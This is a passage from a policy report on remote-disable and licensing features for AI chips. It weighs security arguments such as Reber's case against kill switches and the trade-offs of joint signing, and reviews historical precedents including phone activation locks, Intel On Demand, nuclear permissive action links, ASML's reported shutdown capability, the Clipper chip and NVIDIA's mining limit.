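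*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) defends imperfect controls by comparing them to door locks, which are worth having although they do not stop every burglary. The comparison fits physical attacks, which must be repeated on each chip, better than software flaws, since one discovery can compromise every chip of the same design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs to limit the damage. They also note that companies replace AI chips every few years, which would force attackers to start again if makers fixed the old flaws.

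### Reber's case against a switch

The best-known argument that a switch would be abused comes from the August 2025 post by NVIDIA's David Reber, who calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a gift to hackers. He argues that good security relies on layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and he cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s, as a warning.

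He objects partly to secrecy, describing controls that could disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent" and saying there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. That objection does not apply to an openly documented licence scheme, because buyers would know before paying that the chip needed a licence and who would issue it. CNAS had already argued in January 2024 that its scheme needed neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors.

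*The Chip Security Act*, a reply to NVIDIA from the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, likewise defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access. But the group is defending location checks, which a bill in Congress would require. It agrees with NVIDIA about kill switches, which it calls vulnerabilities, and praises the bill for ruling out any requirement to install one. Press coverage sometimes confused location checks with kill switches. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) used "kill switch" for part of the same bill.

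Reber's complaint about control applies even to a kill switch that is openly disclosed. He compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake. A driver who has read about the remote control in the contract still can't release the brake. Advocates of licensing have to accept this point, because a switch that the operator controlled would not restrain the operator. Whether the operator's lack of control is a flaw depends on whether anyone should have the power to override the operator, and engineering cannot settle that.

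The comparison with "find my phone" fails for the same reason. CAIS Action Fund uses Reber's point to defend location software, saying that the chip's owner would control it, but nobody can defend a kill switch that way.

Reber's claim about hackers depends on the kind of switch. If chips shut down on a remote "off" command, a thief who steals the signing key can stop every chip that trusts it. If chips instead need licences to keep running, a stolen signing key lets the thief run them without permission. To stop lawful users, an attacker would have to destroy the keys, block delivery of the licences or get the authoriser to refuse them. Licences are therefore less useful to hackers than Reber suggests, at least for sabotage.

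Compulsory firmware updates would give some of that power back. NVIDIA already signs the firmware for its chips, so a thief with its signing key could sign a harmful version today, but an operator who distrusts an update can decline to install it. The operator would lose that choice if the chip stopped working without the update.

Thousands of security blocks may leave no single place on the chip to attack, but they all depend on licences from the same source, so Reber's point about a single point of failure still applies to the authoriser. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, regardless of the rules.

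That authority could itself abuse the switch. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, warned in March 2024 that users at home and abroad would fear the US government unilaterally shutting down their computing clusters. O'Gara and colleagues add that even an honest authority would attract attackers because it could disrupt so many users. Limiting the switch to large data-centre chips would protect most people's computers, but not the companies and governments that depend on those data centres.

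### Several parties, several keys

Joint signing is the main proposal for limiting the authoriser's power. Several parties each hold a key, and the chip accepts a licence only if enough of them have signed it. This makes theft harder, but it can also make it easier to stop lawful users. If there are *n* parties and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys to issue a licence, while *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five parties, the choice looks like this:

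| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, so more protection against theft means less protection against refusal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends requiring several signatures to guard against stolen keys. Aarne and Petrie, who are concerned with abuse of power, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough. No state could then disable a rival's chips unless all the others agreed. But any of those states could also license chips that the rest wanted to stop, so the switch would enforce only rules that all of them still supported.

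Requiring many signatures has the opposite effect when the rules are being changed. It protects users from a new restriction that only a few parties want, which is why Petrie and Aarne propose it for updates. A sensible scheme might therefore need few signatures to let a chip run and many to restrict it further. But a signatory could block a necessary change. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign any amendment, leaving everyone else bound.

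According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype of joint control over AI training, and nobody has settled who the signatories would be or what should happen if one does not respond. The last question matters a great deal with a dead-man's switch, because failing to respond has the same effect as refusing.

Somebody also has to guard each key, usually by keeping it in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs messages without revealing the key. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the makers of today's secure processors manage the keys by default, so a different arrangement would need planning.

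The module prevents copying of the signing key, but it cannot verify that a signing request is legitimate. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) studied this problem in AI agents that sign software and documents. Once a signing session is open, the hardware cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker inserted. An intruder in the authoriser's network might likewise obtain valid licences for smuggled chips without stealing the key.

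Security blocks might generate thousands of requests a second, too many for people to check by hand, so software would have to compare them with rules fixed in advance, such as a register of approved chips. Sambrook and Sovio find that the less the operator can specify in advance, the weaker the guarantee becomes, until the only safeguard left is to ask a human. Such rules would work well for routine renewals but not for disputed cases.

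*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. A million chips would need more than 100 batches to keep each theft below the 10,000 chips that worry the paper's author, and the authoriser would have to guard a set of keys for each batch. Because the main design fixes the public key in the chip's wiring, nobody could cancel a stolen key on chips already sold, and the thief could unlock that batch for as long as the chips lasted.

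If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that relied on it would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. The same paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, with strict limits on who can enter them. Each backup is another copy that someone might steal, although with joint signing a thief would still need other keys to sign a licence. Joint signing also gives some protection against loss. If a licence needs three signatures out of five, the chips can still be licensed after two keys are lost, but not after three.

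### Checking that the chip matches its description

These safeguards depend on the chip containing only what its maker says it contains. A hidden command to stop the chip would bypass every rule about signatures. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing a shared switch might plant such a command, or make a rival's chips produce occasional errors that slow the rival's work without revealing the cause.

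Publishing the design lets outsiders look for such things. Chip makers would not want to publish the design of a whole AI chip, but they could publish that of a small security processor and keep the rest secret. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for roots of trust. Designers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit or program follows its specification in every case the proof covers. O'Gara and colleagues think proving everything about a system would probably be infeasible, and would concentrate on the most critical parts. A licence checker is small enough to be a good candidate, but the enclosure around it is much harder to describe mathematically.

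Publication does not always end suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in ways that were hard to spot. They suggest that mutually suspicious countries design the switch together and justify each choice, which would at least make an odd choice harder to hide.

Even if a chip's design is sound, someone could tamper with the chip at the factory. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open hardware with imaging, so that people can compare a finished chip with its published design without trusting the manufacturer. Inspectors would check security blocks by taking apart a random sample. The small features and many layers of modern chips make this difficult. O'Gara and colleagues note that they hinder both attackers looking for a security feature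 and defenders looking for a hidden circuit.

Two rival countries could each supply a security processor for the chip, which would lock unless both processors agreed. Neither country would then have to rely on the other's honesty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost of the security hardware from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Neither country could secretly grant itself permission, but either could stop the chip by making its processor disagree, a risk of sabotage that Aarne and Petrie recognise. With three processors, the chip could follow the majority, provided the countries could agree on who should make the third.

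### Flaws that nobody can patch

Reber's word "permanent" matters more now than when he wrote it. During 2026, AI systems have greatly increased the rate at which people find software flaws, so a maker should expect someone to find mistakes in a switch during the chip's working life. The maker can fix a mistake only if the faulty part can still be changed.

Makers can patch firmware, and the CNAS design would speed up patching by blocking chips that lacked the fix. Petrie and Aarne would write the oldest acceptable firmware version into each licence. An owner with a three-month licence could still ignore a fix for up to three months. A shorter licence would reduce that delay but give the authoriser more control over the chip.

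Reber praises the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws made public in 2018. Companies could reduce the danger in processors already sold by changing the software around them. A security block is harder to repair this way, because its designer has tried to stop any software from getting around it. If the block wrongly refuses valid licences, the maker may be no more able than a smuggler to bypass it.

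Replacing the chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new hardware feature would take one to four years to reach all the leading designs, and that chips with the feature would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from the most advanced AI work. A corrected circuit might take less time to design than a new one, but replacing the older chips would take just as long. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that hardware also needs replacing when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

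*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes mixing several kinds of security block, which makes the switch harder to remove but may make it easier to abuse. An owner must find a flaw in most of the kinds to remove the switch, but an attacker who wants to stop the chip may need a flaw in just one, because the chip can't compute correctly if an essential part stops working. The attacker would still need a way to reach the faulty blocks, but more designs mean more places to look for a flaw.

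AI could also help defenders, who can use the same tools to look for flaws in a design before manufacturing it. Most of the flaws AI has found are in software far larger than a licence checker, and it is unclear whether the surge in discoveries will extend to such small circuits. However, the design cannot change after manufacture, while the tools for attacking it keep improving.

Giving the chip a minimum level of service that nobody can withdraw could protect lawful users from a bad update or a hostile authoriser. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing small clusters to run, or permanently approving certain harmless work. Petrie and Aarne consider a slower fallback mode that would continue without further permission. The minimum must be low enough to preserve the purpose of the switch but high enough to be useful to a company that has lost its licence. The fallback must also be impossible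 to change, or the authoriser could remove it. If someone finds a way to escape the limits through the fallback, the maker can fix the flaw only with the cooperation of the chip's owner, who may be the person using it.

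## Which remote-disable features have been adopted, and why?

Companies and governments have adopted hardware that someone can disable remotely or that needs permission to work. Phone makers added activation locks because owners wanted protection from thieves, and California then required the locks to be on by default. Intel locked some features of its server processors so that it could earn money by selling licences to customers who had not bought those features. The US government put code locks on its own nuclear weapons because the president ordered it. The Dutch company ASML can reportedly shut down the machines that print advanced chips through its servicing access. Of the four, only ASML's arrangement lets a supplier stop a paying customer's whole machine, and the evidence for it is thin.

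### Activation locks on phones

Prosecutors led the campaign for kill switches in phones. Phone theft made up a third of US robberies by 2014, according to the California Assembly's *Bill Analysis* (2014), and Consumer Reports estimated that 3.1 million Americans had a smartphone stolen in 2013. A thief could wipe a phone and resell it for hundreds of dollars, often abroad. George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, pressed the industry to make stolen phones worthless.

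Some phone manufacturers were willing to add locks. In July 2013, Apple and Samsung both demonstrated locks to law-enforcement experts in San Francisco, and Apple released its Activation Lock that September. Samsung offered to install a free lock, made by the Canadian firm Absolute Software, on many of its American phones, but it needed the carriers' approval because they sold most of the phones. Absolute's former chief executive told Computerworld that the five largest carriers were not interested. Verizon denied rejecting the lock and said the software had failed an evaluation. Critics including Gascón suspected that the carriers were protecting their income from phone insurance.

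The carriers' trade group, CTIA, objected on security grounds. It argued that every network operator would know the message that disables a phone, so nobody could keep it secret. Hackers could then send it to one phone number after another, including those of police officers and soldiers, as Computerworld reported. David Reber made much the same case against kill switches in NVIDIA's chips a decade later. CTIA preferred a shared database of stolen phones, which would let networks refuse to connect them. But only a handful of countries took part, so a stolen phone could still work elsewhere.

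In April 2014, while the California and US Senates had bills before them to make kill switches compulsory, the phone industry conceded a voluntary pledge. Sixteen companies eventually signed it, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the largest carriers. They promised that new phones made for the US market after July 2015 would come with a free tool that could wipe and lock a stolen phone, and unlock it if the owner got it back.

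Gascón's office and Mark Leno, the state senator behind the California bill, thought the pledge relied too much on owners to turn the lock on. A thief usually can't tell which phones have an active lock, so deterrence depends on how many do. Suppose an unlocked phone sells for $300 and a locked one for $50 in parts. A stolen phone is then worth $250 on average if a fifth of phones have the lock on, and $75 if nine-tenths do. The committee's analysts compared this to vaccination, which can stop a disease from spreading only if 80 to 95 per cent of people take part.

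Leno's bill therefore required the lock to be on unless the owner opted out. The lock had to survive a factory reset and stop anyone but an authorised user from reactivating the phone. The owner could turn the lock off at any time and could restore a locked phone, which reduced the harm a hacker could do. Emergency calls would still work. A shop that knowingly sold a phone without the lock could face a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

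This kind of lock combines a remote "off" command with a requirement that the owner give permission before a wiped phone will start again. A thief can block the command by keeping the phone offline, but will still need the owner's permission after wiping the phone to resell it.

The bill first failed in the state Senate with 19 votes for and 17 against, two short of the 21 it needed, then passed 26 to 8 in May, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *SB 962*. The governor signed it on 25 August 2014. Huawei, Motorola, Nokia, Sprint and T-Mobile had signed the industry pledge but still opposed the bill in June. They had already agreed to provide a lock, so by then the dispute was largely over whether the law should require one and whether it should be on by default. EFF, a digital rights group, opposed the bill because laws change too slowly to prescribe a particular technology.

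Minnesota passed a similar law the same year. California's market was large enough to influence phones sold elsewhere, and locks have been standard on iPhones and Android phones since 2015, according to Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?*, which summarises a later Ars Technica report.

Thefts fell in several cities, but it is hard to say how much the locks contributed. Between January 2013 and December 2014, iPhone thefts dropped by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco, according to figures from Schneiderman's office reported by SC Magazine. California's law applied only to phones made from July 2015, so these figures reflect at most the effect of Apple's voluntary lock. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Mobile Phone Theft Victims Top 740,000*, the British government estimated that thefts in London fell by between 3 and 15 a day after Apple released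 new iPhones and the software containing the lock. The wide range suggests that the estimate was uncertain.

A Wall Street Journal analysis of four cities, reported in DeGrasse's *Does the kill switch work?*, found that almost two years after Apple introduced the lock, iPhone thefts were well down in San Francisco and Oakland but about the same as before in Austin and Seattle. DeGrasse suggested that thieves could still sell locked phones for parts, and that they knew many owners had not turned the lock on. Policing also changed during the period, and San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77 per cent fall in smartphone thefts after it used a federal grant to put more officers on patrol.

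Gascón's office later credited the law with a 50 per cent fall in San Francisco's smartphone robberies from their 2013 peak. That figure at least covers a period when the law was in force, but measuring from the peak exaggerates the effect, because crime often falls after an unusually high level anyway. The locks probably reduced theft, but these figures do not separate the effect of the locks from that of policing, or the effect of the law from that of Apple's earlier decision.

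Phone locks were adopted because they served the people who bought the phones, and the law then spread them to owners who would not have turned them on themselves. A requirement that covered every maker would also help with AI chips, since a smuggler could otherwise buy a brand without a licence check. The phone law could let owners opt out because most people leave a default setting alone. A licensing rule could not allow this, because a company with thousands of AI chips would have staff looking for ways to avoid interruptions.

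### Paid licences in Intel's processors

Intel On Demand brought signed licences to mass-produced server processors. Intel wanted the feature so that it could sell licences to turn on circuits that were already built into the processors but that some customers had not paid to use. It offered the feature on the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon processors. Customers could buy a permanent activation, either when the processor was made or later, or pay according to use.

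The licences covered extra features, and the processor did its ordinary work without them. Thomas-Krenn's *Intel On Demand* lists three bundles for permanent activation:

- A security upgrade, which unlocked protected areas of memory for sensitive programs and data.
- A communications and storage suite, which unlocked circuits for jobs such as encrypting and compressing data.
- An analytics suite, which unlocked circuits that speed up work on large databases.

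To unlock a feature, the customer loaded an authentication certificate and a licence for the feature onto the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* explains that each licence applied to one processor socket. A company with 10,000 two-processor servers would therefore need 20,000 activations to unlock a feature on all of them. Intel offered permanent activations, whereas Petrie's firmware licences would expire, so Intel's product is better evidence for the signature check than for a dead-man's switch.

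Intel had tried something similar around 2010, when it sold a code that unlocked more memory cache and a feature for running more tasks at once on one cheap desktop processor. Reviewers and enthusiasts were hostile, and Intel soon withdrew the offer. Intel returned to the idea in 2021, saying customers wanted it, but TechSpot describes the result as widely unpopular. TechRadar attributes the repeated failures to an expectation that hardware will be fully usable when sold, whatever the customer later pays for software.

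The largest customers, big cloud companies, also had a commercial objection. They buy so many processors that paying again to use part of each one made little sense to them, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative*. These companies are also among the main buyers of AI chips, so it would be hard to design a licensing scheme that avoided them.

Intel appears to have dropped On Demand, although it does not seem to have announced this. In November 2025, it archived the public repository for the supporting software, ending development there. The newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, and Tom's Hardware found that documentation and public talks about it had disappeared.

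The prospect of revenue led Intel to build On Demand, but it didn't make customers want the product. An operating licence for AI chips could avoid part of this problem by being free. However, a customer who ignored On Demand still had a working processor, while an AI chip without its licence would stop or become very slow. The buyer would give up far more control and get no extra feature in return.

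### Code locks on nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s, the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, including on its allies' aircraft. A congressional committee questioned whether the country had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on those aircraft, according to National Security Archive material republished by OpEdNews. The committee also worried that front-line commanders might fire without authority if a stronger army overran them. Americans also feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that there might be a "psychotic attempt to fire one," according to the National Security Archive. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to lock them.

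Commanders already had orders not to fire without specific authority from the US commander in Europe, but an order cannot physically stop someone who ignores it. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed an electromechanical lock that blocked use of a weapon until someone entered the right code. Like an operating licence, the lock made use depend on permission, which senior commanders could withhold by keeping the code from the people guarding the weapon.

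The military objected that a lock might also stop a legitimate launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already, given what the forces there had to be able to do. The devices were at first called "prescribed action links," but the developers renamed them "permissive action links," hoping this would sound less restrictive to the military.

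On 29 May 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out options for putting locks on nuclear weapons. His *Permissive Action Links* (Wiesner, 1962) estimated each option's cost and completion date and reviewed how useful the locks would be. Eight days later, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those not yet sent, and to asking for extra money to pay for them (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of nearly everything else.

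Kennedy's order covered American forces as well as allied ones. This probably made the locks easier for the allies to accept, because the order did not single them out as untrustworthy. It also gave them some reassurance about American troops. Italy, for example, wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. The United States kept the codes, so the locks did not give Italy that control, but they made it harder for an American unit there to fire a weapon on its own initiative.

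The locks spread more slowly to weapons based in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report. The case for locks was weaker for these missiles because no ally had custody of them and a delay in launching them could matter a great deal.

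Nobody can count the unauthorised launches that the locks prevented, so there are no figures comparable to those for phone theft. Their clearest early effect was political, because the plans to install them removed Kennedy's reason for withholding weapons from the allies.

The government adopted the locks quickly because it owned the weapons, paid for the locks and commanded the officers who objected to them. It would have similar power over AI chips it buys for its own data centres, but much less over a company that sells chips abroad and can lose customers to a competitor.

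Nuclear weapon locks are still a useful comparison for exported chips, because in both cases the hardware sits in another country and the authoriser does not trust everyone who can reach it. However, the United States never sold the weapons to its allies. Nuclear weapons are also almost never used, so a lock rarely interferes with anything, whereas a late licence would stop an AI chip in the middle of paid work. The objection about readiness would therefore come up at every licence renewal.

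### The machines that print the chips

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. According to *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (Bloomberg Law, 2024), American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When the Dutch government discussed it with ASML, the company assured the government that it could shut the machines down remotely.

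In a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2024), unnamed people said that ASML can force a machine to stop through the access it uses for servicing and updates, but they did not explain how. The Register could not find out either, and ASML told it only that the machines need a lot of maintenance. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same anonymous sources, so their coverage does not confirm it.

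There is better evidence that ASML could stop the machines more slowly by refusing to maintain them. An EUV machine has to keep thousands of connected processes within tolerances that can be smaller than an atom, and slight changes in temperature, vibration or alignment can ruin its output. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that obtaining a machine would not give someone the ability to maintain it. According to Bloomberg's sources, the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Customers therefore depend on ASML's continued service much as they would depend on an operating licence, although no cryptography is involved.

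A dispute in 2026 showed why this dependence may matter more than a remote command. US officials told ASML they believed one of its EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML denied ever shipping one there. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the company argued that a machine weighing about 180 tonnes and needing constant service could hardly be moved unnoticed, let alone run without its knowledge. Anyone with a smuggled machine could presumably block a shutdown command by keeping the machine off ASML's network, but would still need parts and expertise.

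The American officials published no evidence. In July, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement at that point (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

TSMC has not publicly objected to the reported switch. Mark Liu, then its chairman, had described the fragility of its factories as a deterrent, telling CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave them unable to operate. TSMC has a reason to accept the switch because it, ASML and their governments all want to keep the machines out of an invader's hands. It might resist a switch meant to enforce rules against TSMC itself. TSMC also cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else. And it may share some of the control, because ASML's service contracts let certain customers do routine maintenance and access their own machines' systems.

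The switch seems to have reassured Dutch officials, but no one can know whether it has helped deter an invasion. ASML has reportedly never had to show that it works.

A chip maker would find the arrangement hard to copy. By May 2024, ASML had shipped just over 200 EUV machines, each the size of a bus and priced at more than €200 million, so it could keep track of every one. AI chips are small enough to smuggle by the thousand, and they can run for years without a visit from the maker's engineers. EUV customers depend on ASML because the machines are so difficult to keep running, whereas a chip maker would have to create that dependence through a licence.

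## Which remote-disable features were rejected, defeated or misused?

Buyers rejected the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Cryptocurrency miners defeated the mining limit that NVIDIA put on its gaming cards in 2021, and NVIDIA accidentally helped them. In Poland, researchers found code that stopped trains made by Newag after rival workshops had serviced them, although Newag denies planting it. All three features worked against people who had lawfully bought the hardware, as a kill switch in an AI chip might, but only the Polish code stopped a whole machine.

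### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset to encrypt calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its device and recalled the original version. In return, the government promised to buy the new version. FBI director William Sessions put the order at 9,000 devices, for about $9 million, in a memo to the White House titled *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993).

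The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993. Nobody had to use it. It offered stronger encryption than most products then on sale, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's secret key, an arrangement called key escrow. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. The two telephones agreed on a new key for each call, the session key.
2. Each chip sent the other a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". It held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the chip's own secret key (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits).
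3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a valid field.
4. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number and take it to two government agencies, each of which held half of that chip's secret key. The two halves together unlocked the session key, and the session key unlocked the call.

The third step resembles a licence check because the chip would not work for users who did not comply. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, wanted to know how well the chips enforced compliance. The NSA gave him a card containing a later version of the chip and agreed to let him publish his findings.

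A receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key was genuine. It had to rely on the checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore have a computer try values until the chip accepted a field that was useless to the police. Clipper would still strongly encrypt the call, but the government could no longer listen.

The government played this down in June 1994. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quoted Blaze's estimate that the search would take 28 minutes, too long to set up a telephone call, and said a criminal could more easily use another encryption device. The delay would have mattered less for email or stored files, which later chips in the family were meant to protect. NIST also wrote that government researchers had already known and accepted that a determined user could nullify the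 feature, though the public learned this only from Blaze.

An operating licence for an AI chip should not have this particular flaw, because its signature would be far too long to guess.

NVIDIA uses Clipper as its main historical argument against kill switches, and says its flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control, but did not help anyone eavesdrop on them. Critics also feared that a thief or a corrupt official would get into the store of keys, which would have exposed every user. That fear was reasonable, but no such breach is known, and Clipper sold too poorly to be much of a test.

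#### Why buyers refused it

Hardly anyone outside the government wanted a Clipper telephone. NIST asked for public comments in July 1993, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). In a March 1994 poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it. According to Blaze's caption to a Flickr photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

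Secrecy was one reason for the distrust. Sessions had written in his memo that the scheme must be flawless and must also "create a strong perception that it is faultless." But the NSA classified Skipjack, the chip's encryption method, so independent experts could not examine it freely. The government invited a small panel of outside specialists to review it. They reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, but the public remained unconvinced.

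A chip maker that asks customers to trust an unpublished licence checker because a few approved reviewers vouch for it should expect a similar response. Publishing the design would have satisfied only some of Clipper's critics. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, objected to giving keys to any third party, which publication would not have changed.

Clipper also required a special chip, when by the early 1990s ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no cost. Blaze thinks buyers would have rejected it for this reason even if the government had solved the problems of trust and security. No free program can replace an AI chip, though, so a buyer who disliked the licence would have to find another maker's chip, which might be slower.

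#### What ended key escrow

Kehl and her co-authors call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for the chip. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, instead attribute the failure of the wider policy mainly to the technology industry's fear of losing foreign sales. They based this conclusion on interviews with eleven people who had been involved, including officials, executives and campaigners. None named the flaw Blaze found as decisive, and only one, a former NSA technical director, doubted that industry had much influence.

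The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the key escrow policy outlasted the Clipper chip. By January 1995 an analyst was already calling Clipper dead. The government then proposed key escrow in software, with private companies holding the keys. In October 1996 it offered to let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they committed to building products with key recovery, the new name for escrow. Export licences would last six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though it is unclear how many intended to build it. The 1996 offer resembles current proposals to relax export controls on AI chips that carry governance features.

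The incentive failed because other governments would not take part. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. American companies could then argue that foreigners would buy encryption elsewhere. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody examined this argument very closely. He thought a product sold in Turkey, for example, might have been acceptable if Turkey held the keys. Nobody tried this, and by the end of 1999 the United States had lifted nearly all its limits on exporting consumer encryption.

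Escrow also turned out to be less necessary than officials had feared. According to Blaze, US investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards, and gamers could not find them in shops. Miners earned money by making their cards repeat a calculation millions of times a second, and the number of repetitions per second is called the hash rate. Before launching the GeForce RTX 3060 that February, NVIDIA announced that the card's driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half, while games would run at full speed.

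NVIDIA offered miners a separate range of cards with no display outputs. This suited NVIDIA as well as gamers, because miners could not later resell them to gamers and undercut NVIDIA's new cards.

NVIDIA said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip would stop anyone from removing the limit. Miners got around the limit without breaking the handshake, because NVIDIA itself released a test driver for developers that lifted it in some configurations. This happened in mid-March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale. NVIDIA said it had included internal code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating online. To use it, some miners had to attach a monitor to each card, or a cheap plug that imitated one.

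The card accepted the driver because it was genuine NVIDIA software, and the card had no way to detect that NVIDIA had released it by accident. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but cards already sold still accepted it, so owners of the original RTX 3060 could keep using it to mine at full speed. From May 2021, NVIDIA shipped a revised RTX 3060 that required a newer driver, and added the mining limit to new versions of three faster cards under the label "Lite Hash Rate".

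The revised limit lasted longer, but miners gradually got around it. By August 2021, a popular mining program could reach about 70 per cent of a limited card's full speed. Other programs used the spare capacity to mine a second currency at the same time, which the limit did not detect. In May 2022, about a year after the cards went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum ended mining that September, and NVIDIA reportedly dropped the limit from its drivers a month later.

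The limit probably did little for gamers. Retailers in Germany and Austria were charging about three times the list price for NVIDIA cards in mid-May 2021, and prices had fallen by roughly half by July. But Ethereum's currency lost more than half its value over the same weeks, and China was shutting down its miners. Card prices rose again with the currency in the autumn, even though most new cards now had the limit. The limit did have some effect on which cards miners wanted, since they paid more for older cards without it. They showed little lasting interest in the mining cards that NVIDIA offered as an alternative. Revenue from those cards peaked at $266 million in the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, well below the $400 million NVIDIA had forecast, and fell to $24 million two quarters later.

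For AI chips, the episode is most relevant to licensing in firmware. A limit that the maker can change through an update is only as secure as the maker's control over its updates. One mistaken release with a valid signature could remove the limit from every chip of a given model, and a smuggler would need only one copy of it. Makers could reduce the risk by signing test versions with a separate key that chips on sale do not accept, by requiring several people to approve each release, and by using rollback protection, which prevents a chip from returning to the faulty version after it installs a corrected one. But few owners would install the correction unless the chip stopped working without it.

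An update process can also fail through theft. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole a large amount of data from NVIDIA and demanded that the company remove the mining limit from its cards. The group also leaked two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing software. Both had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malicious programs. The certificates did not unlock the cards, but a stolen key for signing AI chip licences would be far more useful to an attacker.

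The mining limit also makes it harder for NVIDIA to present its current opposition to kill switches as a matter of principle. In its 2025 post against them, NVIDIA approves of software that works with "the user's knowledge and consent." The company did disclose the mining limit before selling the cards, and halving a card's mining speed is much less severe than disabling the card. Even so, NVIDIA sold mass-market chips that detected a lawful use and slowed it down, and owners had no official way to switch this off.

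### The Polish trains

The Polish manufacturer Newag built a series of electric trains called Impuls for regional railways. An independent workshop, SPS, won the tender for a major overhaul of some of them. From spring 2022, according to RAILTARGET, trains stopped working after SPS had serviced them, and SPS could not find a fault. Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023) dates the first failures to 2021. An employee searched the internet for help and found Dragon Sector, a team of Polish hackers.

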